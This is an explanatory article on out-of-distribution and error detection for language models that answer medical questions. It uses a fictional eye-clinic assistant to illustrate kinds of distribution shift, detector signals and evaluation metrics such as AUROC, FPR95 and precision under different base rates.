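# Out-of-distribution detection for large language models in medical question answering: methods and evaluation pitfalls

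## Medical question answering by language models, and what a detector adds

Medical question answering is the use of a computer program to answer questions about health, disease and treatment from patients, students or clinicians. Since about 2023 the program has usually been a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to continue text. These models write fluently even on subjects where their answers are poor, so a reader cannot tell a good answer from a bad one by its tone. One response is out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, in which a detector compares a question, or the model's behaviour on it, with a set of examples that count as normal and flags the case if it differs too much. The term OOD has several competing meanings for language models. Here a question is OOD if it comes from a different source than a stated reference set. Much of the useful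 evidence comes from related work that tries to flag wrong answers regardless of the question's source.

Many people rely on such answers. By OpenAI's own count, more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam surveyed 3,488 US adults for the Pew Research Center in June 2026 (*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 2026). Of these, 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, 25% to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor.

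How often the answers are wrong depends on who is asking, what they ask and who marks the answers. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested three chatbots in July 2026 on 150 questions about breathing and lung disease. Respiratory physicians, who did not know which model had written each answer, judged 88% of ChatGPT-5.5's answers clinically acceptable, 81% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's and 74% of Grok 4.1's. They found major safety errors in 3%, 6% and 10% respectively. A third of the questions were designed to describe emergencies, so these are not error rates for everyday questions.

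In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 15,555 real health conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A Gemini model, not a clinician, rated about one in five as high-risk. Each conversation took the score of its worst message, and the collection dates back to December 2022, so it includes many answers from models that OpenAI has since replaced. In the NOHARM benchmark, which physicians marked, recommendations carried potential for severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, according to the summary in *No-Harm-Jury* (2026).

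Most of these questions were probably ordinary. Breathlessness and cough are among the most common medical complaints, so a detector that flagged only unusual questions would likely have missed most of the bad answers.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model handles text in tokens, which are short pieces of writing. A common word is often a single token, while a drug name may take several. Given the question and whatever part of the answer already exists, the network computes one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

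p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating until it picks a token that marks the end. Models that write out long reasoning before the answer work the same way.

Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to these probabilities. If the only three candidates have logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at T = 1 are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the program picks a token other than the most likely one about a third of the time. At T = 0.5, the probability of the most likely token rises to 0.87. Because sampling is random, the same question can produce different answers on different runs, and several detection methods use these differences.

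The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. This product shrinks as the answer grows, so twenty tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.12. Many scores therefore use an average over tokens instead. Both approaches measure how likely the wording is as a continuation of the text, so a false sentence that resembles many sentences in the training data can score high. Sha, Yu and colleagues (2026) make the same point about training in *A roadmap for medical large language models*. Rewarding a model for predicting the next token does not by itself guarantee that its output is factual or logically valid.

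The network computes the logits by passing every token through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers for that token, called its hidden state. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. A mechanism called attention lets each token's hidden state draw on the tokens before it, so the last token's hidden state reflects the whole text. Questions on similar subjects tend to have similar hidden states, which is why many detectors measure distances between them.

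Two common ways to adapt a general model to medicine are fine-tuning and retrieval. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, specialised set of examples, which changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged. The system searches a collection of documents, such as clinical guidelines, and inserts the passages it finds before the question. Developers use retrieval to reduce hallucinations, which are fluent outputs that are false or unsupported. They often combine the two methods.

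### Multiple choice and open answers

Researchers test medical models in two main formats. In multiple choice, the model picks from a few options, and marking is trivial. Detection is also easier, since the detector can use the model's probabilities for the letters A to D directly. In the open format, the model writes its own answer, as it would for a patient, and researchers need a procedure for deciding whether that answer is right. This procedure is called the correctness function. It can, for instance, measure word overlap with a reference answer or use a second model to grade the answer.

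Five datasets come up repeatedly in the experiments:

- MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination.
- MedMCQA has more than 194,000 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance examinations, across 21 subjects.
- PubMedQA asks research questions that a model must answer with yes, no or maybe from the abstract of a scientific paper.
- COVID-QA has 2,019 questions that 15 biomedical experts wrote and answered from 147 scientific articles about COVID-19.
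- BioASQ is a recurring challenge with questions from biomedical experts, which call for a yes or no, a name, a list or a short summary.

None of the five is a sample of what patients type into a chatbot. How capable a model appears also depends heavily on the question format. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*. It scored above 90% on MedQA but 42% on 192 open-ended cases from HealthBench, a set that 262 physicians developed, and 42% was still the best score among the models tested. The two scores are not directly comparable, because HealthBench marks an answer against a physician's list of things it should and should not contain. Even so, a detector that works well on examination questions has been tested on the easier format.

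### An eye-disease assistant and a question about COVID-19

In the example used throughout, the assistant on an eye clinic's website is a language model fine-tuned on questions about eye disease. Patients ask it about glaucoma drops and cataract surgery, but one patient asks how to treat COVID-19.

EYE-LLaMA (2024) is a version of LLaMA 2 that its developers trained further on about 766,000 ophthalmology texts, mostly abstracts of scientific papers, and then fine-tuned on about 34,000 question-answer pairs, 15,000 of them written by GPT-3.5. Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025) gave this model the COVID-QA questions and report in *Polysemantic Dropout* that it mostly hallucinated on questions outside its field. They found that MentaLLaMA, a model for mental-health analysis, instead tended to connect unrelated questions with mental health.

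If the reference set is the fine-tuning data or the clinic's past questions, the COVID-19 question is OOD, but the answer may still be adequate if the original model's general training text covered COVID-19 well enough. The assistant can also give the wrong dose for an eye drop, even though that question is in-domain. Scoring a detector on finding COVID-19 questions therefore measures something different from scoring it on finding wrong answers.

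### The parts of a detector

A detector starts from a signal, which is anything measurable about the question, the answer or the network while it runs. A rule turns the signal into a suspicion score, a single number that is higher for more suspect cases. The detector flags cases that score above a threshold. For a flagged case, the system can answer anyway, answer with a warning, withhold the answer, or refer the patient to a clinician.

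The method that Gupta and colleagues built for EYE-LLaMA measures how much damage the network can take before its answer changes. They switched off the most active neurons in one layer, five at a time and up to thirty, and asked the question again after each step. They used a model from OpenAI's GPT-4o family to judge whether the new answer still meant the same as the original. The idea is that a specialised model stores what it needs for familiar questions redundantly, so its answers to them survive more damage. The score is 1 minus the fraction of neurons needed to change the answer, so an answer that changes early scores high.

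That raw score is hard to interpret on its own, so the method compares it with the scores of held-out eye questions and calculates what share of them look at least as strange as the new question. It does this for three layers and combines the results. If the combined value falls below a chosen limit, the method flags the question, and whoever runs the system decides what to do with it. On the COVID-19 questions, the method achieved an AUROC of 0.83, which means that a random OOD question had an 83% chance of scoring as more suspect than a random in-domain one.

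The right threshold depends on what the system does with a flagged question. A stricter threshold misses fewer COVID-19 questions but raises more false alarms by flagging ordinary questions about eyes. If a flag only adds a line of warning, the clinic can tolerate many false alarms, though patients may soon stop reading the warning. If a flag sends the question to a nurse, every false alarm uses the nurse's time. If a flag withholds the answer, it does little harm when the patient can ring a doctor, but more when they can't.

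Timing also matters, because a detector that needs only the question can act before the model writes anything. Other detectors have to wait for the answer, and some need many answers. The method above, for example, can take fifteen or more extra runs of the model for one question.

### What a detector can use at each level of access

The choice of signal depends on how much of the model the detector's operators can access. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes three levels of access: white-box, gray-box and black-box.

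| Access | Available signals | In the eye clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to the weights (white-box) | Hidden states, attention, the effect of switching neurons off, and everything below | The clinic runs an open model such as EYE-LLaMA on its own machines |
| Token probabilities (gray-box) | The probability of each token in the answer, and everything below | The clinic rents a model whose supplier returns probabilities with the text |
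| Text only (black-box) | The question, the answer, repeated answers, and the confidence that the model states in words | The clinic rents a model that returns nothing but text |

Papers use these names differently. *UQLM* (2025), which describes a software package for such scores, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) both classify methods that use token probabilities as white-box. A result labelled "white-box" may therefore require only those probabilities or access to the whole network.

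Many of the most widely used models are available only through a programming interface or a website. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, note that many mainstream models do not provide logits or hidden states. They sort the methods that need only text into five families: asking the model to state its confidence, comparing several sampled answers, analyzing the model's explanations, using more than one model, and hybrid methods that combine several signals. They tested 24 methods on four models, and the hybrids did well under most conditions.

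Xiao and colleagues put every question to each chatbot twice, some days apart, through the public websites. ChatGPT-5.5 gave clinically consistent answers to 94% of the questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash to 89% and Grok 4.1 to 85%. The websites showed the model's name but not its exact version, hidden instructions or temperature. Any of these could have changed between the two rounds, so Xiao and colleagues did not attribute the differences to random sampling alone. A detector that relies on repeated answers from a model hosted by another company has the same problem, and a threshold that the clinic set in spring may no longer suit the model offered under the same name in autumn.

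The clinic can get around part of this problem with a small open model of its own. It would run each incoming question through that model and compare the hidden state with those of past questions, which requires no access to the rented model. The comparison can show that a question about COVID-19 is unusual for an eye clinic, but not how well the rented model will answer it.

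## What "out-of-distribution" means for a language model

The term comes from research on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. Developers know what they trained a classifier on and usually assume that new inputs will come from the same distribution, meaning the same source with the same mix of cases. An OOD input breaks that assumption. If a classifier can only answer "cat" or "dog", a photograph of an aeroplane is OOD, and either label is wrong.

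Xu and Ding (2024), in *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that the usual split between training and test data may not apply to large language models, because people now adapt pretrained models to a task with little or no further training. Their definition of OOD detection still requires a list of known classes, which an open question from a patient does not have. This was less of a problem for older medical software because, as *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* notes, it worked within narrow and well-defined domains. A chatbot that will discuss anything lacks the obvious reference set available to a program that looks for diabetic damage in photographs of the retina.

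### Five notions behind one term

Researchers who call a medical question OOD may mean that it is unlike the model's pretraining data, the general text from which the model first learned. Developers usually keep this data secret, and publishing it would only partly help, because it is about as large as the public web. A patient's exact sentence about itchy eyes is probably not in the data, but thousands of similar sentences are, and researchers have no agreed rule for how similar a question must be to count as in-distribution. The one clear case is text written after the data was collected, which cannot be in it. Otherwise, nobody outside the developer can check a claim that a question is OOD for the model.

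It is more practical to compare a question with the fine-tuning data or with the calibration data, which developers set aside to choose a detector's threshold. These sets are small enough to inspect, so researchers can test claims about them. The choice of set still matters. GPT-3.5 wrote many of the question-answer pairs used to fine-tune EYE-LLaMA, so a real patient's misspelled question about glaucoma could be typical of the clinic's past questions but quite unlike the fine-tuning data.

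Sometimes OOD means outside the product's intended scope, which people decide and document. The model card for Google's *MedGemma 1.5 4B*, an open medical model, states that MedGemma "has not been evaluated or optimized for multi-turn applications". A patient's third message about conjunctivitis is therefore outside what Google tested, even if its wording is ordinary. The eye clinic may also forbid its assistant from advising on dose changes even though its archive contains many such questions, so measuring distance from past questions cannot identify this boundary.

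Other questions are unanswerable as asked. "Can I stop my drops now?" has no right answer until the patient says which drops and why, and underspecified questions like this are a common test of abstention. Some questions are nonsense. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) used a benchmark called Med-HALT, which includes made-up medical questions and multiple-choice questions with no correct option. An unanswerable question may still be typical of the reference set, since patients often leave out the name of their drops.

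Finally, some papers treat a question as OOD because the model answered it wrongly. Being wrong is a property of the answer, so it depends on the model, sampling and the correctness function. Because of sampling, the same model can answer a question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, although the question's source hasn't changed.

*Safeguarding large language models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) lists hallucination, out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs and uncertainty as separate requirements for software that supervises language models. Of the six tools it compares, all address hallucination and three address uncertainty, but only one addresses OOD inputs. A clinic's hallucination filter may therefore not recognise unfamiliar questions.

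### Kinds of shift

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways new inputs can differ from the training data. Under covariate shift, the input changes but the right label stays the same, as when a program trained on handwriting is given typed letters. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a class the model has never seen. For the eye clinic, "presure drops sting is that normal" is a covariate shift from "Is stinging a normal side effect of glaucoma drops?" because both should get the same answer, while the COVID-19 question is a semantic shift.

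Usage varies. Xu and Ding use "OOD detection" only for detecting semantic shift, and call the detection of covariate shift "anomaly detection". These terms are also difficult to carry over from classifiers to language models. Under semantic shift, a classifier cannot give the right label because that label is not on its list. For a language model, semantic shift makes an error more likely but does not guarantee one, because the model can write any answer and may have learned the right one in pretraining.

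Covariate shift can produce errors too. Gao, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) stress-tested six leading models on six medical benchmarks. Trivial changes to the prompt flipped answers. The models also often guessed correctly after the researchers removed a key input such as an image, which suggests that they were relying on something other than the medical evidence.

Near and far OOD describe how far an input departs from the reference data. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) includes a reference set of requests to a bank to transfer money. A question about an account balance is near OOD for this set, because it comes from the same domain but belongs to a different class. For a reference set of film reviews, the question "Who was the first American in space?" is far OOD. Liu and colleagues tested the first LLaMA models, from 2023, by comparing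 hidden states without any fine-tuning. On far OOD, the AUROC was about 0.99 at every model size. On near OOD, it was about 0.89 for the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, and between 0.96 and 0.98 for the largest, with 65 billion. These models are now outdated, but the gap is a good reason to ask which kind of OOD a reported score refers to.

Here, near-OOD inputs in medicine differ only in content, while far-OOD inputs also differ in style, format or field. The distinction is not always clear. "What can I take for covid?" from one of the clinic's own patients is near OOD if medicine counts as a single field. The COVID-QA questions Gupta and colleagues used are further out of distribution, because biomedical experts wrote them from scientific articles. Some of the 0.83 AUROC their method achieved may therefore reflect the style of the questions rather than their subject.

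### Where a question comes from and whether the answer is right

An output is also OOD if it differs from the reference answers, for example if the clinic's assistant starts repeating one word or switches to legal boilerplate. Either the question or the output can be OOD without the other. When the model MentaLLaMA connected unrelated questions with mental health, the questions were OOD but the answers resembled its usual ones. A filter that checked only for unusual answers could easily have let these answers through.

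Neither kind of OOD settles whether an answer is right. In the table below, the reference set is the eye clinic's past questions.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain question | A patient asks how long to wait between two different eye drops, and the assistant recommends at least five minutes. | A patient asks how often to use latanoprost, a glaucoma drop, and the assistant says twice a day. The usual dose is once a day. |
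| OOD question | A patient asks how to treat mild COVID-19 at home, and the assistant recommends rest, fluids and paracetamol and lists the signs that call for a doctor. | A patient asks the same question, and the assistant recommends antibiotics, which do not work against a virus. |

A perfect OOD detector would flag the bottom row, while a perfect error detector would flag the right-hand column. How much the difference matters depends on how many cases fall into each cell. Suppose the clinic receives 1,000 questions, 950 of them about eyes, and the assistant gets 10% of the eye questions and 40% of the others wrong. It then gives 95 wrong answers about eyes and 20 about other topics. Although the assistant is four times as likely to get an OOD question wrong, the perfect OOD detector, which flags all 50 of them, would catch 20 wrong answers, miss 95 and hold up 30 correct ones.

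### Four hard cases

Suppose a new glaucoma drop is approved a month after the developer finished collecting training text, so the drug is absent from the pretraining data. It is also absent from the clinic's past questions at first, but within a year patients may have asked about it hundreds of times. Questions about it are then in-domain for the clinic, although the model still has no training data on the drug. These questions are within scope and answerable throughout. They may not look unusual either, because a question about how often to use the drops may differ from many others only in the drug's name. Sha and colleagues list outdated knowledge as a challenge separate from distribution shift, and this example shows why. If the system retrieves the drug's official leaflet, the model can answer correctly even though the question still comes from the same distribution.

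A rare disease that textbooks cover well gives nearly the opposite result. Choroideremia is an inherited disease of the retina that a small clinic may see once in several years. The model has probably read good descriptions of it and may answer well. A question about it is not OOD if it came from one of the clinic's own patients. Li and colleagues note that an outlier can come from a sparse region of the training distribution without any shift. A detector that measures distance from past questions will probably flag the choroideremia question anyway, which is a false alarm by the definition used here.

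A familiar case with one decisive detail changed is more troubling. Suppose a patient with glaucoma already uses latanoprost and needs a second drop. Timolol is a standard choice, but if she also has severe asthma it is the wrong one, because it can cause dangerous breathing problems in people with asthma. The added detail barely changes the wording of the question but changes the right answer, which is the reverse of covariate shift. It is not semantic shift either, because glaucoma, timolol and asthma are all familiar. The clinic may well have had patients exactly like her. The question is ordinary by every comparison with past data, and the model may confidently give the usual answer. Researchers who study inflexible clinical reasoning build whole test sets from such cases.

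The COVID-19 question from the running example is OOD relative to the fine-tuning data and outside the scope of an eye clinic's assistant. It is not OOD relative to pretraining, since LLaMA 2 dates from 2023, when the web already had plenty of text about the disease. It is also answerable as asked. Anyone who reports that a detector "works" on this question should say which of these facts the detector responded to.

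### What uncertainty and distance measure

Li and colleagues argue that the usual detectors do not measure what their name promises, and that better formulas will not repair them. They aim the main argument at detectors built on classifiers. It runs as follows:

1. OOD detection is supposed to establish whether an input came from a different distribution than the reference data.
2. A classifier learns whatever separates its own classes. It has no reason to learn what separates those classes from everything else in the world.
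3. The distance between a new input's features and those of the training data shows whether the input looks unusual to that particular network. An input from elsewhere can look perfectly normal to it.
4. The classifier's uncertainty shows how hard it is to choose among the known labels. An in-domain input can be ambiguous, and an OOD input can look clear-cut.
5. Both kinds of score therefore make errors that no choice of threshold will remove.

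A classifier's features are the internal numbers from which it computes its labels, much like a language model's hidden states. Li and colleagues showed that these features can fail to distinguish OOD inputs. They trained a small image network, ResNet-18, to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The network had learned nothing that separates dogs from cats, and a standard distance score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.54, hardly better than chance. For larger networks, they trained a simple classifier on the features of both in-domain and OOD images. Even with this unfair advantage, it could not completely separate the harder OOD sets from the in-domain images.

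A second difficulty is that only some of the features help, and which ones depends on the OOD data. Picking the most useful features raised the AUROC of the distance score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the features that worked best for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer cannot choose them without knowing what kind of OOD inputs the model will receive.

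The image classifiers were unsure about photographs containing several objects, even though these came from the same collection as the training images. Uncertainty scores separated these photographs from OOD ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. At thresholds that accepted 95% of in-domain images, common uncertainty scores missed more than 60% of OOD images on average across 14 image models. Li and colleagues also tested one language model, BART, on judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its uncertainty scores missed more than nine in ten examples from two other datasets. One of these, SNLI, has the same task and three labels, so BART probably labelled many of its examples correctly. If so, BART's low uncertainty failed to show that the examples came from another dataset but was a fair estimate of its chance of being right.

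Several popular remedies help less than one might hope. One is to measure epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from too little data, often by training several models and checking where they disagree. This uncertainty would vanish with unlimited in-domain data, but OOD inputs would still exist. Another remedy, training the model to be unsure about a collection of outliers, improved detection on most test sets but cut accuracy by over 10% on images under covariate shift. Scale helps, but slowly. The largest vision model tested, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data, still had an error of over 5% on a hard near-OOD task, and no detector using its features could have removed that error.

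A model of the reference data itself might seem to avoid all this, because it gives the probability density p(x), which says how common inputs like x are among in-domain cases. Detection needs something else. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is OOD are

P(OOD | x) / P(in-domain | x) = [p(x | OOD) / p(x | in-domain)] × [P(OOD) / P(in-domain)]

and the in-domain density is only one term of this. Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with in-domain data from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD data from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The values 2 and −2 are equally rare in-domain, with a density of about 0.054 each, so a density score treats them as equally suspect. But 2 is about 7.4 times as likely under the OOD distribution as under the in-domain one, while −2 is about 400 times less likely. Likelihood-ratio methods try to supply the missing term, for which they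 need some assumption about what OOD data look like.

It is less clear how much of this applies to a medical chatbot. Li and colleagues tested mostly image classifiers (ResNets and vision transformers), along with some image generators, but no large language models answering questions. The claim that a network learns only what separates its own classes is weaker for a model trained to continue all kinds of text, as LLaMA's near-perfect far-OOD scores also suggest. The claim about uncertainty applies better to language models. When Liu and colleagues used newsgroup posts as the reference set and scored the same LLaMA models by the probability of the most likely label, the AUROC was only 0.44 to 0.62. The models had not yet been fine-tuned on those labels, however, so the comparison is harsh.

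### Should a clinic care where a question comes from?

A clinic could reply that the source of a question doesn't matter as long as patients don't receive harmful advice. On this view, an uncertainty score works as intended if it flags a confusing question about eyes and lets through an easy one about COVID-19. Li and colleagues partly agree. They write that many real applications should prefer a model that handles mild covariate shift, such as images from another hospital, to one that only flags it. Similarly, a patient who misspells "pressure" still needs an answer, so only flagging his question doesn't help him.

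This is a good objection to OOD detection as a goal, but it does not justify relying on the usual evidence for OOD detectors, such as a high AUROC for telling eye questions from COVID-QA questions. If the clinic wants to catch wrong answers, it should test the detector on right and wrong answers and call the task error detection.

The source of a question does matter for one purpose: judging whether a measured error rate still applies. If the clinic has checked 500 answers about eye disease and found 8% of them wrong, that figure describes only answers about eye disease. If a third of the questions one winter are about COVID-19, the clinic no longer knows its error rate, even if every answer happens to be right. An OOD detector can warn the clinic of this change, and for that purpose it should measure where the questions come from.

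### Errors on familiar medical questions

Whether OOD status can serve as a proxy for error also depends on why models make mistakes. Looking for wrong answers among unfamiliar questions would be reasonable if models erred mainly because they lacked knowledge. Kim and colleagues compared seven general models with four specialised in medicine, defining medical hallucination broadly as any instance of misleading medical content. In the median general model, 76.6% of answers were free of hallucination, against 51.3% in the median medical model. Physicians traced 64–72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events rather than to gaps in knowledge.

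One interpretation of the first result, in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), is that broad pretraining gives a model a factual grounding that narrow tuning can weaken. The comparison cannot establish this, because the models differed in more than their medical training. In the first version of the study, from March 2025, the medical models were derived from the original LLaMA and were compared with much newer systems such as o1-preview and Gemini 2.0. A fairer test keeps the base model fixed. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, physicians rated 15.4% of answers from MedGemma 4B as inaccurate, compared with 18.5% for Gemma 3 4B, the general model Google built it from. Medical training seems to have helped modestly in that case.

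In the first result, general models with no medical specialisation gave the better answers. Even without the claim about tuning, this suggests that a question's distance from a medical fine-tuning set does not reliably predict whether a model can answer it correctly.

The finding about reasoning bears more directly on whether OOD questions and wrong answers coincide. In an example from the first version of the study, the researchers gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, a published case report and asked it to put the events in order. One annotator noted that the answer left out a gastric bypass operation from six years earlier, which was crucial to the diagnosis. The model did not need rare knowledge to include it. But when seven people with medical degrees or equivalent expertise marked answers about 20 case reports, their agreement on the type of hallucination was only 0.27 on a scale from 0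 to 1, so a precise split between reasoning and knowledge is hard to defend. The review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* also advises caution, since the finding comes from a single study and dataset.

Other studies find different proportions, partly because they classify errors differently. In *Med-HEAL* (2026), GPT-4o labelled 286 of 348 wrong answers (82%) as incomplete reasoning, though an answer could have several labels. *Performance Gaps and Optimization Strategies in Chinese Medical Large Language Models* classified 11,909 errors and found that 40% were omissions of key points, 17% were failures of causal inference and 16% were hallucinations. An omission could come from either cause, since the model may never have learned the point or may have failed to identify it as important.

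Missing knowledge clearly matters in some tasks. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* compared a model's reviews of 213 prescriptions with and without added drug information. The model hallucinated on 19.7% of the prescriptions without this information and 4.7% with it. Most of the hallucinations without it were wrong doses or invented drug interactions. Eight of the ten that remained with it concerned interactions, mostly in prescriptions that combined more than two drugs.

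In the eye clinic, an OOD detector would be most useful for questions like the one about the newly approved drop, provided that it reacts to an unfamiliar drug name in an otherwise ordinary sentence. It would do little for the patient with asthma, because her question resembles the clinic's past questions and the model's training data very likely included the warning that timolol is dangerous for people with asthma. If the answer was wrong, the model would have failed to apply that warning to her case.

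## How a detector is scored

Researchers score OOD detection and error detection with the same metrics. The example below uses fictional numbers and concerns wrong answers. The eye clinic's assistant has answered ten questions, and a clinician has marked the answers. A detector has given each answer a suspicion score between 0 and 1, which the clinic reads as the probability that the answer is wrong. Answer G, the timolol recommendation for the patient with asthma, is wrong but looks ordinary.

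| Answer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Clinician's mark | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | right |

The clinic chooses a threshold and flags every answer that scores at or above it. The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags; papers also call it the true positive rate, sensitivity or recall. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of right answers that the detector flags. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags answers A to E, which include three of the four wrong answers (75%) and two of the six right ones (33%).

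### The ROC curve and AUROC

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. As the clinic lowers the threshold from 1, the detector first flags A, B and C, and the detection rate rises to 75% with no false alarms. The detector then flags D, E and F, which raises the false-alarm rate to 50% while the detection rate stays at 75%. Flagging G raises the detection rate to 100%, where it stays as the threshold falls further. The area under the curve is 0.75 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.875.

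This area is the AUROC. It equals the fraction of pairs of one wrong and one right answer in which the wrong answer ranks higher, with a tie counting as half a pair. Four wrong and six right answers make 24 pairs. A, B and C each outrank all six right answers, which gives 18 correctly ordered pairs, and G outranks H, I and J, which gives three more. The AUROC is 21/24 = 0.875. It measures how well the detector ranks wrong answers above right ones, which statisticians call discrimination.

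This calculation uses only the order of the scores. If g is a strictly increasing function, then g(a) > g(b) exactly when a > b, so replacing every score s by g(s) leaves the order of every pair unchanged. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give the example of a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but doctors who used the usual threshold would then advise even women at extremely high risk against advanced surgery. In the table above, the same division reduces A's score to 0.0095. The AUROC is still 0.875, but a threshold of 0.5 no longer flags anything.

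An AUROC below 0.5 means that the ranking is backward. Reversing the sign of the score would turn an AUROC of 0.2 into 0.8. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) scored texts by how improbable they were under Llama 2 7B. With newsgroup posts as the reference set and single sentences from film reviews as the OOD cases, the AUROC was 0.008. The posts were much longer than the sentences and therefore less probable, so they looked more suspect. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 0.992, but when the OOD cases were full-length film reviews, the same reversal would lower it from 0.755 to 0.245. A developer who does not know what the OOD questions will look like therefore cannot know which direction is right.

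### FPR95 and the choice of positives

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no clinic would use, whereas FPR95 is the false-alarm rate at the single threshold where the detector catches 95% of the positives. A lower FPR95 is better. The table has only four wrong answers, so catching 95% means catching all four. This requires lowering the threshold to 0.30, which also flags D, E and F, so FPR95 is 3/6 = 50%.

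Without answer G, FPR95 would be 0 and the AUROC would be 1. In a larger test set, FPR95 depends less on any single answer, but it still depends mostly on the positives that are hardest to detect, so it can rank detectors differently from AUROC. Zhang and colleagues also tested a medical version of Llama 2, using PubMedQA questions as the in-domain cases and general reading-comprehension questions as the OOD cases. A score computed from the question had an AUROC of 0.90 and an FPR95 of 43%. A score computed from the model's answer had a worse AUROC, 0.79, but a better FPR95, 37%.

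Before comparing such figures, a reader has to check which cases each paper counts as positives. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that some papers use the in-domain cases, some use the OOD cases, and others do not specify. Gupta and colleagues treat OOD questions as positives in their tests of EYE-LLaMA. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), which trains image and text classifiers on examples of outliers, also treats OOD cases as positives. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the widely used image detector ODIN, treats in-domain images as positives.

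The two choices give FPR95 different meanings:

- With OOD cases as positives, it is the share of in-domain cases that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of OOD cases.
- With in-domain cases as positives, it is the share of OOD cases that the detector misses when it accepts 95% of in-domain cases.

The same applies to right and wrong answers. If the right answers in the table are the positives, the detector must accept all six, so the threshold must be above D's score of 0.70. The detector then catches A, B and C but misses G, which makes FPR95 1/4 = 25% instead of the earlier 50%. Neither figure describes the detector better. The second is more useful to a clinic that can tolerate only a few false alarms, and the first to one that must catch nearly everything. The wording in papers can also be confusing. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) defines FPR95 as the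 share of OOD samples mistaken for in-domain ones, then describes it as a measure of "false alarms", although for a clinic an OOD question that gets through is a miss.

AUROC does not have this problem. Anyone who swaps the positives and also reverses the score gets the same value.

### Precision and the base rate

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. A nurse can use it to judge how likely a flag is to be justified. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector in the table flags five answers, three of which are wrong, so its precision is 60%.

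Precision depends on the base rate, the share of positives among all cases. Suppose a detector catches 95% of OOD questions and raises false alarms on 10% of in-domain questions. If a clinic tests it on 5,000 of each, it raises 4,750 true alarms and 500 false ones, so its precision is 4,750/5,250, or about 90%.

Now suppose that only 100 of 10,000 questions are OOD. The detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 10% of the 9,900 in-domain questions, which is 990 false alarms. Its precision is 95/1,085, or about 9%, so the nurse would open roughly eleven flagged questions to find one that was OOD. The general formula is

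precision = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

where d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and b the base rate. The table applies it to 10,000 questions, with d = 0.95 and f = 0.10 throughout.

| Share of OOD questions | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,750 | 500 | 90% |
| 1 in 6 | 1,583 | 833 | 66% |
| 1 in 20 | 475 | 950 | 33% |
| 1 in 100 | 95 | 990 | 9% |

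The second row uses the test ratio from *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, one OOD example to five in-domain ones. To reach even 50% precision in the last row, the detector would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to just under 1% while still catching 95% of OOD questions.

In the last row, a flag still raises the probability that a question is OOD from 1% to 9%, and only five of the 8,915 unflagged questions are OOD. Plain accuracy would not reflect this, because it would rank the detector (90% correct) below a rule that never flags anything (99% correct).

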